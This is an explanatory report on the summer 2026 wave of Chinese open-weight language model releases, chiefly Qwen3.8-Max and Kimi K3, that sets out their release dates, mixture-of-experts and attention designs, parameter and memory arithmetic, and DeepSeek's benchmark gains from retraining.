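# Qwen3.8-Max and the Chinese open-weight AI releases of summer 2026

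## What was released, and when

Qwen3.8-Max, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is a large language model that reads and writes text and code. Alibaba opened it to paying customers on 3 August 2026. Ten days later the company published the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, for anyone to download. Four other Chinese developers (Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai) launched models with downloadable weights in the same few weeks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was larger than Qwen3.8-Max and came out before it. The leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish the weights of their flagship models.

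The launches moved share prices and revived an argument over how far Chinese developers trail American ones. Vey-Sern Ling, a managing director at the bank Union Bancaire Privée, told Bloomberg that many investors underestimated Chinese models and that the gap was "narrowing fast", in a report published by Deccan Chronicle as *Alibaba Releases Biggest AI Model With Performance Rivaling Anthropic* (2026). Moonshot AI was more reserved about its own model, which its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), places behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. Estimating the gap in months requires correct dates, and most of these models have more than one.

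### Terms

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with its input. Training adjusts the parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The count gives a rough idea of how much computing power and data went into a model, though Oman Observer's *Alibaba unveils its largest AI model yet* (2026) cautioned that a higher count does not automatically make a model better.

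Models read and write in tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and developers charge by the token. Both K3 and Qwen3.8-Max can take in up to a million tokens at a time, enough for a large codebase or hundreds of pages of documents.

Both also use a mixture-of-experts design. Much of the network consists of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters, and their number largely determines how much computation each token requires. Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters, about 4% of its total. The unused experts still take up memory, because the next token may be routed to them.

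Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then makes the base model usable. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers now put much of this effort into agents, models that use tools such as a code editor or a browser to carry out a task over many steps. A developer can also post-train an existing base model again, for longer or on better tasks. DeepSeek and Z.ai both did this in the summer of 2026, so some of the season's new versions were retrained models rather than larger ones.

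A developer can keep a finished model's weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), or it can publish the weights. Open weights let users adapt the model and run it on their own hardware without the API. *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*, by the Yicai reporter Lv (2026), distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, which usually also disclose the training data, the complete source code and the training process. Everyday usage is looser, and the article itself calls DeepSeek's model "open-source". MiniMax likewise announced that it was "open-sourcing" its video model when it put the weights online, so "open weights" is the safer description for all the models here.

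### The developers

Alibaba, an internet company based in Hangzhou, is by far the most established of the five. Its Qwen team builds the models and its cloud business sells access to them. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that competes with Alibaba, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba is also one of Moonshot's backers, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026).

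DeepSeek, also a start-up, became famous outside China in early 2025, when its V3 and R1 models set off a fall in technology shares and raised doubts about American companies' spending on AI. Z.ai, the international brand of Zhipu, develops the GLM series. Zhipu is listed on the stock market in Hong Kong, as is MiniMax, which makes language models and video and music generators.

Tencent also released the weights of one of its Hy models in early July and of a much larger one at the end of August. ByteDance unveiled a video generator on the same day as MiniMax. Lv reported that the American company Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August and said it planned to open its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2.

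### The sequence

DeepSeek released previews of two V4 models, Pro and Flash, in April, and published the weights of V4-Pro that month. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The software developer Simon Willison keeps a dated log of Chinese releases, *110 posts tagged “ai-in-china”* (2026), which covers most of the later ones.

| Date (2026) | Developer | Model | What became available |
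|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Apps and API |
| 19 July | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | Preview inside Alibaba's own products |
| 27 July | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Weights |
| 31 July | DeepSeek | V4-Flash-0731 | API and weights |
| 31 July | MiniMax | H3 (video) | Launch, with weights to follow |
| 3 August | MiniMax | H3 (video) | Weights |
| 3 August | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | API |
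| 13 August | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Weights of the Qwen3.8-Max model |
| 13 August | DeepSeek | V4-Pro-0813 | App, website and API, then weights |
| 14 August | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-27B | Weights |
| 14 August | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Launch, with weights due two weeks later |
| About 26 August | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Weights |
| About 26 August | Z.ai | GLM-5.3-Flash | A further model in the GLM-5.3 line |
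| 29 August | Tencent | Hy4 Preview | Weights |

Moonshot launched K3 just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where observers expected President Xi Jinping to lay out Beijing's priorities for AI. For its first eleven days, K3 was available only as a hosted service. Developers could send it requests but could not inspect, modify or run it themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out on launch day. Moonshot said it was still working out technical details with the companies that would host the model and with the maintainers of open-source software. On 27 July it put the weights on Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. It also released a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's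 First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The files come to 1.56 terabytes, which is too large for most people's computers.

Between those two dates, on 19 July, Alibaba made Qwen3.8-Max-Preview available to customers through its Token Plan and two of its products, Qoder and QoderWork. It gave the parameter count and promised the weights soon, but had not yet given details of the architecture, training data, benchmark results or release schedule, according to TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). The preview shows that a working version existed by then, but outsiders had little information to judge it by.

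DeepSeek released its V4-Flash update on Friday 31 July, three days before Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on Monday 3 August. Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reported the update within hours, and the suffix 0731 in the model's name refers to the date. Readers misdate this release more often than the others, because press coverage on 3 August treated the two models as twin developments. The Oman Observer article does give the Friday date, but further down. DeepSeek cannot have been responding to Alibaba's launch, and had aimed to release its update in mid-July.

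DeepSeek's 31 July release was a retrained version of its April preview, with the same structure and size. It affected only customers of the V4-Flash API and people who downloaded the new weights. DeepSeek's app and website, and the API for the larger V4-Pro, did not change, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026).

V4-Pro followed on 13 August. Some accounts give the 12th because of the time difference. Willison logged the model at 11:59 p.m. on 12 August, when it was already the next morning in Beijing. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware and models, reports that DeepSeek's change log lists the 13th, and Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) also dates the release to that Thursday. Willison found no obvious announcement page and at first could not confirm that DeepSeek would publish the weights, but an update to his entry says they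 are on Hugging Face.

Alibaba posted the Qwen3.8-Max weights the same day. Qwen3.8-Max, at 2.4 trillion parameters, was never the largest open-weight model in the world, and calling it that is a second mistake about the release. K3, at 2.8 trillion, had already been available for download for seventeen days. In the August headlines, "biggest" and "largest" meant the biggest of Alibaba's own models. Before K3, the largest of the leading open models was DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion parameters in its preview version, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

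Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August. The company used the same base model as GLM-5.2 but greatly expanded the post-training, which Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) describes as an attempt to improve coding and cybersecurity performance without a larger underlying model. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks for additional safety evaluation, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). *GLM-5.3*, the model card that describes the released weights, reports a finding that may explain the delay. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws "developed faster than we expected" as the developers scaled up post-training. A developer cannot recall weights that others have copied, as it could change or withdraw a hosted service, so any safety check meant to affect the release has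 to come first.

The wait between hosted launch and open weights was zero days for V4-Flash, three for H3, ten for Qwen3.8-Max, eleven for K3 and a planned fourteen for GLM-5.3. The hosted launch is the better marker of what a developer could do by a given day, while the date of the weights matters to anyone who wants to run the model independently or worries about others doing so. Dating Qwen3.8-Max from its preview rather than its weights makes it twenty-five days earlier, which is noticeable when estimates of the gap between countries are a few months.

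### Alibaba's Max models

Alibaba had already released the weights of many Qwen models, including one with 397 billion parameters in the Qwen3.5 generation and one with 27 billion in the Qwen3.6 generation. But customers could use its top models, the Max tier, only through Alibaba's own services. As recently as May 2026, the company chose not to release Qwen3.7-Max, a decision that Willison contrasts with the reversal two months later. The Qwen3.8 weights were the first from the Max tier that Alibaba made public. Moonshot and DeepSeek already routinely released the weights of their flagship models. By doing the same, Alibaba gave competitors, including rival cloud companies, a version of the best model it sold.

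The downloadable model on Hugging Face is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, after its total and active parameter counts. In the model card, Qwen describes Qwen3.8-Max as the official version based on this model, with more features. The hosted version accepts images, can answer without writing out its reasoning first, includes built-in tools and handles a million tokens by default. The downloadable version accepts only text and reasons before every reply. Its native limit is 262,144 tokens, which users can extend to about a million.

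Because of these differences, a test result for one version may not apply to the other. In its launch announcement, Alibaba (2026) reported second place in Vision Arena, a public ranking of models on visual material. That rank applies only to the hosted model, because the downloadable one doesn't accept images. The two should be much closer on text and code, but a careful comparison still needs to identify the version tested.

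Alibaba then released smaller models that far more people could run. Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and fits on a well-equipped laptop, came out a day after the Max weights. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters with only 6 billion active, came out around 26 August. Alibaba presented it as an early look at Qwen4's architecture.

### MiniMax's video model

MiniMax H3 generates video, unlike the Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek releases that accounts of the summer often list beside it. It takes any combination of text, images, video clips and sound, and produces up to fifteen seconds of footage with stereo audio at up to 2K resolution. MiniMax launched the model on 31 July and said it planned to open the weights "in the coming days", subject to applicable laws and regulations. It released them on 3 August.

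The system has three modules, H3-Context-IR, H3-Base and H3-Regenerate-2K, according to iFeng's *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026). MiniMax's technical description makes their roles fairly clear. One part of the process works out in language how the user's materials relate to the video they want, and the base model generates a low-resolution version. The system then uses the base model's abilities again to regenerate that version at 2K, still referring to the original materials. MiniMax prefers this to a separate sharpening program because small text and fine detail are hard to reconstruct once lost.

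H3 is not comparable with Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max, because tests of coding, research or office work do not apply to it. Its success in video rankings also doesn't show how far apart Chinese and American language models are. MiniMax's comparable model is M3, whose weights the company released in June, before the weeks that drew the attention. M3 accepts text, images and video and produces text, according to NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3*. MiniMax built it for long documents, coding and agent work.

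### Releases since August

Moonshot has since put a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its API on 23 October and promised the full weights by 4 November. On launch day Willison noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that no model with open or promised weights had ever come so close to the top. MiniMax's *New Releases* lists an open-weight music model from August and, by mid-November, two more models. M3.1 Flash is a faster and cheaper language model for agent tasks. H3-Image is an open-weight image generator that MiniMax built on its video model.

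## How large the models are, and what size measures

The parameter totals in headlines about Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are accurate, but each model uses only about 4% of its parameters for each token. The total affects how much a model can learn, while the number used per token is a better guide to the cost of running it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither number for their flagship models.

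### How a token reaches its experts

Each model represents a token as a vector, a list of 7,168 numbers in K3 and 8,192 in Qwen3.8-Max. The vector passes through 93 layers in K3 and 92 in Qwen3.8-Max, and each layer revises it twice. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward step, which contains the experts, transforms each token's vector separately. Moonshot AI and Qwen list the dimensions in their model cards, so anyone can count the parameters a token uses.

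Suppose K3 is reading Python code and the next token is a bracket. K3's first layer has an ordinary feed-forward network. In each of the other 92, the following happens:

1. A router, which is a small linear layer, computes a score for each of the layer's 896 experts.
2. The layer selects 16 experts by score and skips the other 880.
3. A projection shortens the bracket's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, and each of the 16 experts transforms the shorter vector.
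4. The layer adds up the 16 results, weighted by router score, and projects the sum back to 7,168 numbers.
5. Two shared experts, which run on every token, transform the full-length vector, and the layer adds their output to the sum.

If a layer runs two of its four experts, and the four score 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, it runs the ones that scored 0.9 and 0.6. Dividing each of those scores by their sum gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. K3 does the same with the sixteen experts it runs in each layer. Every layer has its own router and its own 896 experts, so the bracket passes through 1,472 routed experts in total.

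An expert is a small feed-forward network that learns along with the rest of the model, as codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains. No one assigns it a subject such as law or chemistry. The shared experts learn transformations that nearly every token needs. Without them, many of the 896 experts would have to learn the same transformation separately, because a token routed to one expert can't use what another has learned.

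Qwen3.8-Max works the same way with different numbers. Each layer has 512 routed experts, of which 10 run, plus one shared expert.

The published dimensions also show that nearly all of K3's parameters are in its routed experts. Each routed expert consists of three grids of numbers, each 3,584 by 3,072, which together contain about 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the total is 2.72 trillion, or about 98% of the model. The sixteen experts that run in each layer hold 49 billion parameters across all layers. The other 55 billion active parameters are in parts that every token uses, mainly attention and the shared experts, so K3 uses almost 4% of its parameters while running fewer than 2% of its routed experts. In Qwen3.8-Max, the routed experts hold 2.37 trillion parameters, and the ten that run in each layer hold 46 billion across all layers.

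An expert counts towards the total even if the router hardly ever picks it. This can easily happen in training, because experts that receive more tokens learn faster, score higher and then receive still more. In V3, DeepSeek countered this by adding a small correction to each expert's score and moving it up or down by a fixed step after every batch. With nearly a thousand experts, fixed steps either overshoot or take too long. Moonshot's replacement, Quantile Balancing, calculates the correction directly from each batch's scores. In a batch of 896,000 tokens, each K3 expert should receive 16,000, so the method calculates the correction that would have given each expert that many and applies it to the next batch.

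### Attention over a million tokens

In ordinary attention, or full attention, a layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. It compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token and averages the earlier values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. The layer must therefore keep the keys and values of the whole input in memory, in a store called the KV cache. The millionth token requires a million comparisons, so the total work grows with the square of the input's length.

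Linear attention replaces this growing store with a matrix of fixed size. K3's version is Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA. A KDA layer runs 96 copies of the mechanism side by side, called heads, and each head has a matrix S of 128 by 128 numbers. When a token arrives with query q, key k and value v, the head does three things:

- Decay: S ← Diag(α) S
- Correct: S ← S + β k (v − Sᵀk)ᵀ
- Read: output = Sᵀq

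Here α is a list of 128 retention rates between 0 and 1, one for each row of the matrix, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the head writes. The model recomputes both for each token. The term Sᵀk is the value the matrix currently returns for this key, so the head writes only the difference between that value and the new one.

Suppose a program sets x to 5 and much later sets it to 8, and both lines produce the same key. The simplest form of linear attention adds each new value to the matrix, so a later query for x would return 13. In KDA, the old value fades a little with every token. If the retention rates between the two writes multiply to 0.9, the 5 has faded to 4.5 by the time the head writes the 8. The head computes the difference, 3.5, and adds it at full strength, so a query for x now returns 8.

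Each token takes the same amount of computation, however long the input. But once more than 128 keys have gone into the matrix, some must overlap, and the head can no longer return each stored value cleanly. Both models therefore keep some layers of full attention, at a ratio of about one to three.

Qwen3.8-Max repeats a block of three linear-attention layers and one full-attention layer 23 times, for a total of 69 linear layers and 23 full ones. K3 also has 69 linear layers, but it has 24 full ones because its final layer uses full attention too. Its ratio is therefore not exactly three to one, although some accounts say it is. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) confirms K3's layer counts from the released configuration file and finds that the median share of full attention among seven models from 2026 was also a quarter. Moonshot had tested the three-to-one ratio in Kimi Linear,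 a 48-billion-parameter model from October 2025. K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, used full attention in every layer, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

Qwen's linear layers use Gated DeltaNet, an older relative of KDA. It makes the same correction but has one retention rate for the whole matrix, so it can't keep some rows for a long time while clearing others quickly. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that another developer compared the two while designing its own model. In models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching to KDA lowered the prediction error (the loss) by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. Moonshot's own tests also favoured KDA, both on small artificial tasks, such as reversing a sequence, and on standard benchmarks comparing Kimi Linear with a Gated DeltaNet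 version trained by the same recipe. KDA is probably somewhat better, though both developers compared the two in models far smaller than K3 or Qwen3.8-Max.

codepointer has worked out what the mix of layers saves in memory. At two bytes per number, each full-attention layer in K3 stores 1,152 bytes per token. The 24 full layers together add 27 kibibytes for every token, where 93 would add 105. For an input of 1,048,576 tokens, the most K3 accepts, that works out at about 29 gigabytes instead of 112. The KDA matrices take up a further 0.2 gigabytes whatever the length, so for inputs under roughly 2,900 tokens the mixed design actually uses more memory.

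The saving is at most 93 divided by 24, or about 3.9 times. Compression inside the full-attention layers saves much more. K3 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), a DeepSeek technique that stores one short vector per token and rebuilds the keys and values of all 96 heads from it. Without MLA, each full-attention layer would store about 43 times as much. If K3 also used full attention in every layer, a single million-token input would take up 4.8 terabytes. Together, the two techniques reduce that to 29 gigabytes.

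Qwen3.8-Max saves memory differently, by having 64 query heads share four sets of keys and values in its full-attention layers. By the same calculation, its cache grows by 92 kibibytes per token and reaches about 95 gigabytes at its limit of 1.01 million tokens. That is more than three times the size of K3's cache, but a quarter of what Qwen3.8-Max would need if every layer used full attention.

Moonshot also says KDA makes K3 generate text up to 6.3 times faster when the input is a million tokens long. This exceeds the 3.9-fold limit on memory, so the comparison presumably includes other gains, such as room to serve more requests at once. Some of the memory saving disappears in daily use. Agents send the same long history to the model repeatedly, and servers avoid reprocessing it by storing intermediate results. With KDA, a server has to save copies of the matrices along the way, because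 the next request could diverge at any point. The serving program vLLM saves copies every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, according to SemiAnalysis, so memory use still grows with length.

### Where the designs part

K3's most unusual component is Attention Residuals, which change how information passes from layer to layer. In nearly all large language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum, and the next layer reads that sum. After dozens of layers, the early contributions are hard to separate from the total. K3 replaces the plain sum with attention across layers. Each layer compares a learned query vector with stored results from earlier in the stack and takes a weighted average of those results.

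Storing the output of every layer would take a lot of memory, so K3 groups its layers into blocks of twelve, with nine in the last block. A layer can draw on the token's original vector, one summary for each completed block, and the sum so far within its own block. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) found that this gives a layer at most nine sources in the released model. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes layer 90 reading the raw output of layer 1, but in the released version that output reaches layer 90 only as part of a summary of layers 1 to 12.

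The technique adds about 4% overhead to training and 2% to running the model, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Moonshot reports that it makes training about 25% more efficient, so the same result takes about 20% less computation. On those figures, the gain easily outweighs the overhead. DeepSeek V4 also changed this part of the network, but by widening the running sum.

The models also track word order differently. Qwen3.8-Max encodes each token's position in its full-attention layers. K3 has no position encoding and relies on the decay in its KDA layers, where older material has faded more. genaiassembling credits this design for K3's ability to handle a million tokens without further adaptation. The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max has to extend its native range fourfold to reach that length.

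Much less is known about how Alibaba trained its model. The company had not published a technical report at launch, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026) notes that the design closely follows Qwen3.5. Moonshot, by contrast, published 47 pages and changed most of the main components between K2 and K3.

### Total size against computation

A model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token it processes, so the number of operations per token is about twice the number of active parameters.

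| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 208 billion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% | 190 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 98 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 26 billion |

These four models rank in the same order by total size and by computation per token, but the gaps between them differ. Qwen3.8-Max is one and a half times the size of V4-Pro and uses nearly twice the computation per token. For some other models the order reverses. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and Z.ai's GLM-5 has 744 billion, but K2 uses about a fifth less computation per token because it activates 33 billion parameters to GLM-5's 40 billion.

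The estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which hardly matter for a short question but account for most of the computation on a very long input. After a million tokens of input, K3's 24 full-attention layers need at least 1.2 trillion operations to produce the next token, about six times the figure in the table. Moonshot has since reduced this computation in K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November, by using DeepSeek Sparse Attention in those 24 layers. A small learned component selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, and the layer attends only to those, as Raschka describes. All the earlier tokens stay available for later queries, so the change saves computation more than memory.

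Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* attributes most of the cost of serving a model to its active parameter count and KV cache. The price also depends on the hardware and on what the developer decides to charge. Nesov concludes that developers have little reason to keep the total parameter count small once they have solved the technical problems of spreading a model over many chips. If so, totals will keep rising quickly, and a new record will be an increasingly weak indicator of how much computation went into a model.

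The computation needed for training also depends on the active count. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, because the program must also calculate how to adjust every parameter it used. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reported training on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training K3 on the same amount of text would have taken 3.2 times as many.

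### The claim of 2.5 times better efficiency

Moonshot says that K3 improved "overall scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times over K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that this refers to how much the model improves for a given amount of training computation. K3 does 3.2 times as much work per token as K2, so the claim does not mean that K3 costs less to run.

The evidence is a set of scaling curves in Moonshot AI's technical report. Developers usually produce such curves by training models of increasing size with each recipe and plotting the prediction error against the computation used. The horizontal distance between the curves shows how much more computation the old recipe needs to reach the same error. A factor of 2.5 means K3's recipe reaches that error with 40% of the computation.

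In its launch post, Moonshot credits the 2.5-fold gain to KDA, Attention Residuals and the sparser experts "together with refined training and data recipes". If Attention Residuals account for a factor of 1.25 and the gains multiply, everything else contributes a factor of two, and better data could be a large part of that. A developer who copied only the published architecture probably wouldn't get the full gain.

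The claim is plausible because K2 was a year old by then and the AliceAI experiment independently found a benefit from KDA. But Moonshot measured the factor itself, against its own earlier model. American developers also improved their recipes during that year, by amounts they have not published, so it is unclear from the figure whether Moonshot gained on them.

### How the American models may compare

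Some analysts argue that total size makes the Chinese models look closer to the American ones than they are. Their argument starts from the diminishing returns of adding experts. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) reports that when Moonshot designed K2, it found that adding experts while holding computation fixed consistently lowered the prediction error. But the gain is much smaller than the increase in size. *token economics* (jianyuh, 2026) recounts earlier research on routed models, in which one with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters performed about as well as an ordinary model with 1.3 billion, so having 64 times the experts had roughly the same effect as having four times the active parameters.

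Adding active parameters takes more computation than adding experts, but it improves a model more. A model with more active parameters does more computation on every token and can make good use of more training text. If a developer increases the training text in proportion to the active parameters, training computation grows with the square of the active count, so doubling that count quadruples the computation. Doubling the number of experts adds hardly any. On this view, K3 is a smaller advance than one would expect from its total parameter count, and a model with a similar total but several times the active parameters would be a much larger advance.

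Leading American models may be like that, but every figure for them is an outside estimate. One analyst guessed in the summer of 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 650 billion active parameters and Claude Mythos 5 about 1.3 trillion, which would be six and twelve times as many as K3. Using hardware costs, the analyst calculated that Anthropic would earn gross margins of 83 to 89% serving models of that size at its API prices. The estimated gap in total parameters is smaller. Elon Musk, whose company makes the rival Grok models, has put Anthropic's Opus at about 5 trillion, less than twice K3's total.

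These numbers are very uncertain. The cost calculation shows that Anthropic could afford to serve models that large, but not that it does, since smaller models at the same prices would be more profitable. Alan D. Thompson, who keeps a table of model sizes, warns that an entry of 2 trillion means anything from 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion with the wider margin that the research group Epoch AI uses. Even if the estimate of Opus 4.8's active parameters is twice the true number, Opus 4.8 would still activate three times as many as K3. The largest American models probably activate more parameters than K3, but nobody outside the companies knows how many more.

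Total size still matters because a model has to store facts in its parameters. One analysis of mixture-of-experts models found that total parameter count was a much better predictor than active count of how many obscure facts a model could reproduce. The same analysis used factual recall to estimate the size of closed models, putting GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 5.3 trillion. Critics have disputed its method. If the estimates are even roughly right, the American models are ahead on total size too.

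Moonshot similarly argues in its technical report that open models had stayed near a trillion parameters while their developers concentrated on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. It warns that continuing to refine base models of the same size would bring open models closer to one another while the best closed models pulled further ahead. K3 was an attempt to catch up in pre-training, and it tripled the active parameter count and nearly tripled the total. DeepSeek's retrained models help show what a developer can still gain without increasing size.

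K3 shows how far off these estimates can be. After its launch, but before Moonshot disclosed the number of active parameters, the analyst behind the 650 billion figure for Opus 4.8 guessed that K3 had about 65 billion. The model card later gave 104 billion. The guess was more than a third too low, even though Moonshot had already published the total size and the number of experts, which Anthropic and OpenAI keep secret for their models. The same analyst had calculated that, after allowing for the benefit of extra experts, Opus 4.8 was effectively six times the size of K3 and Mythos 5 fourteen times. With the correct count, those ratios fall to about four and nine.

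## What retraining alone achieved at DeepSeek

Of the summer's releases, DeepSeek's V4-Flash-0731 comes closest to a controlled test of post-training. DeepSeek kept the April preview's architecture and parameter count of 284 billion, and retraining changed only the parameters' values. The model's score rose from 61.8 to 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model completes by running commands in a terminal. DeepSeek then retrained the much larger V4-Pro and reported gains of about the same size.

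The comparison is imperfectly controlled, because nobody outside DeepSeek knows exactly what changed. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, the company attributed the improvement largely to a new round of fine-tuning, or post-training, but did not explain how it differed from the first. DeepSeek may have used better tasks or far more computation.

### Why Hugging Face lists 304 billion parameters

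The model's download includes DSpark, an optional module that speeds up text generation, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a copy of the model card. DSpark accounts for the extra 20 billion parameters in the Hugging Face total of 304 billion that Willison (2026) reported on release day in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, so that total is consistent with the claim that the model itself had not grown.

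A language model normally has to finish one token before starting the next. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) introduced a version of speculative decoding, in which a small network drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in a single pass. If the draft is seven tokens long, as in the model card's sample settings, and the main model accepts the first five, it replaces the sixth with its own token and discards the seventh, so one pass produces six tokens.

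The main model determines every final token, so the module should speed up answers without improving them. The part that determines test scores still has 284 billion parameters. Such a module also explains why NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) lists the official V4-Pro at 1.65 trillion parameters, while the preview had 1.6 trillion.

### Two sizes, before and after

DeepSeek published scores for both model sizes before and after retraining, and NVIDIA reproduces them. The first nine tests below are agent tasks. Humanity's Last Exam consists of difficult academic questions, which the models answered here without tools.

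| Test (score out of 100) | Flash preview | Flash-0731 | Pro preview | Pro-0813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 61.8 | 82.7 | 72.1 | 87.9 |
| NL2Repo (code repositories) | 39.4 | 54.2 | 38.5 | 61.5 |
| Cybergym (cybersecurity) | 38.7 | 76.7 | 52.7 | 83.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 7.3 | 54.4 | 12.8 | 62.7 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (tool use) | 49.7 | 70.3 | 55.9 | 74.1 |
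| Agents' Last Exam (mixed agent tasks) | 15.8 | 25.2 | 16.5 | 25.7 |
| AutomationBench (workflows) | 10.8 | 25.1 | 12.8 | 31.8 |
| DSBench-FullStack (DeepSeek's internal test) | 37.0 | 68.7 | 41.8 | 71.1 |
| DSBench-Hard (DeepSeek's internal test) | 25.8 | 59.6 | 31.1 | 67.2 |
| Average of the nine agent tests | 31.8 | 57.4 | 37.1 | 62.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 34.8 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 42.7 |

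The retrained Flash beat the Pro preview on all nine agent tests, although Pro has nearly four times as many active parameters and more than five times as many in total.

Retraining raised the average score on these tests by almost five times as much as the step up in size from Flash to Pro. Retraining added 25.6 points to Flash and 25.7 to Pro, while moving from Flash to Pro added 5.3 points in the preview versions and 5.4 in the retrained ones. The average is crude because the tests are so different, and DeepSWE, where both previews scored very low, has a large influence on it. Without DeepSWE, retraining still added about 23 points at each size.

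On Humanity's Last Exam, retraining and larger size helped about equally. Retraining added 3.0 points to Flash and 5.0 to Pro, while the larger size added 2.9 points before retraining and 4.9 after. Post-training for agent work evidently helps much less on questions that depend on expert knowledge.

### The independent retest

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested V4-Flash-0731 on the day of its release. The model scored 50 on the firm's index, a weighted average of ten benchmark results, compared with 40 for the preview and 44 for the Pro preview. In the firm's run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model scored 79%, 17 points more than the preview. This implies that the preview scored 62%, almost exactly DeepSeek's figure, but the two sources' scores for the new model differ by nearly four points. Most of the improvement DeepSeek reported therefore also appears in outside testing. The new model produced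 12% fewer tokens than the preview over the whole index, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement.

The largest gains were again in agent work. Under the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, three agent tests make up half of the index. Six of the other seven components also improved, but together they account for only a little over two of the ten points gained. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, stayed at 37%, which Artificial Analysis considers consistent with the model's unchanged size. This result is expected if factual knowledge depends mainly on total parameters, as the analysis of factual recall in the previous section suggests. The retrained model did decline a little more often when it couldn't answer correctly, giving a wrong answer to 84% of such questions, down from 96% before retraining.

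Index scores from different dates are easy to misread. V4-Flash-0731 had risen to 52 by 7 August, although DeepSeek had not changed the model. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) had switched to stronger grading models, which raised scores slightly. GLM-5.2, also unchanged, went from 51 to 53. The official V4-Pro scored 53 too, nine points above its preview, but perhaps one or two of those points come from the new grading. The April scores are even more misleading because they come from an older version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gives the Flash preview 47 and the Pro preview 52. Comparing that 52 with the later 53 would wrongly suggest that retraining V4-Pro achieved almost nothing.

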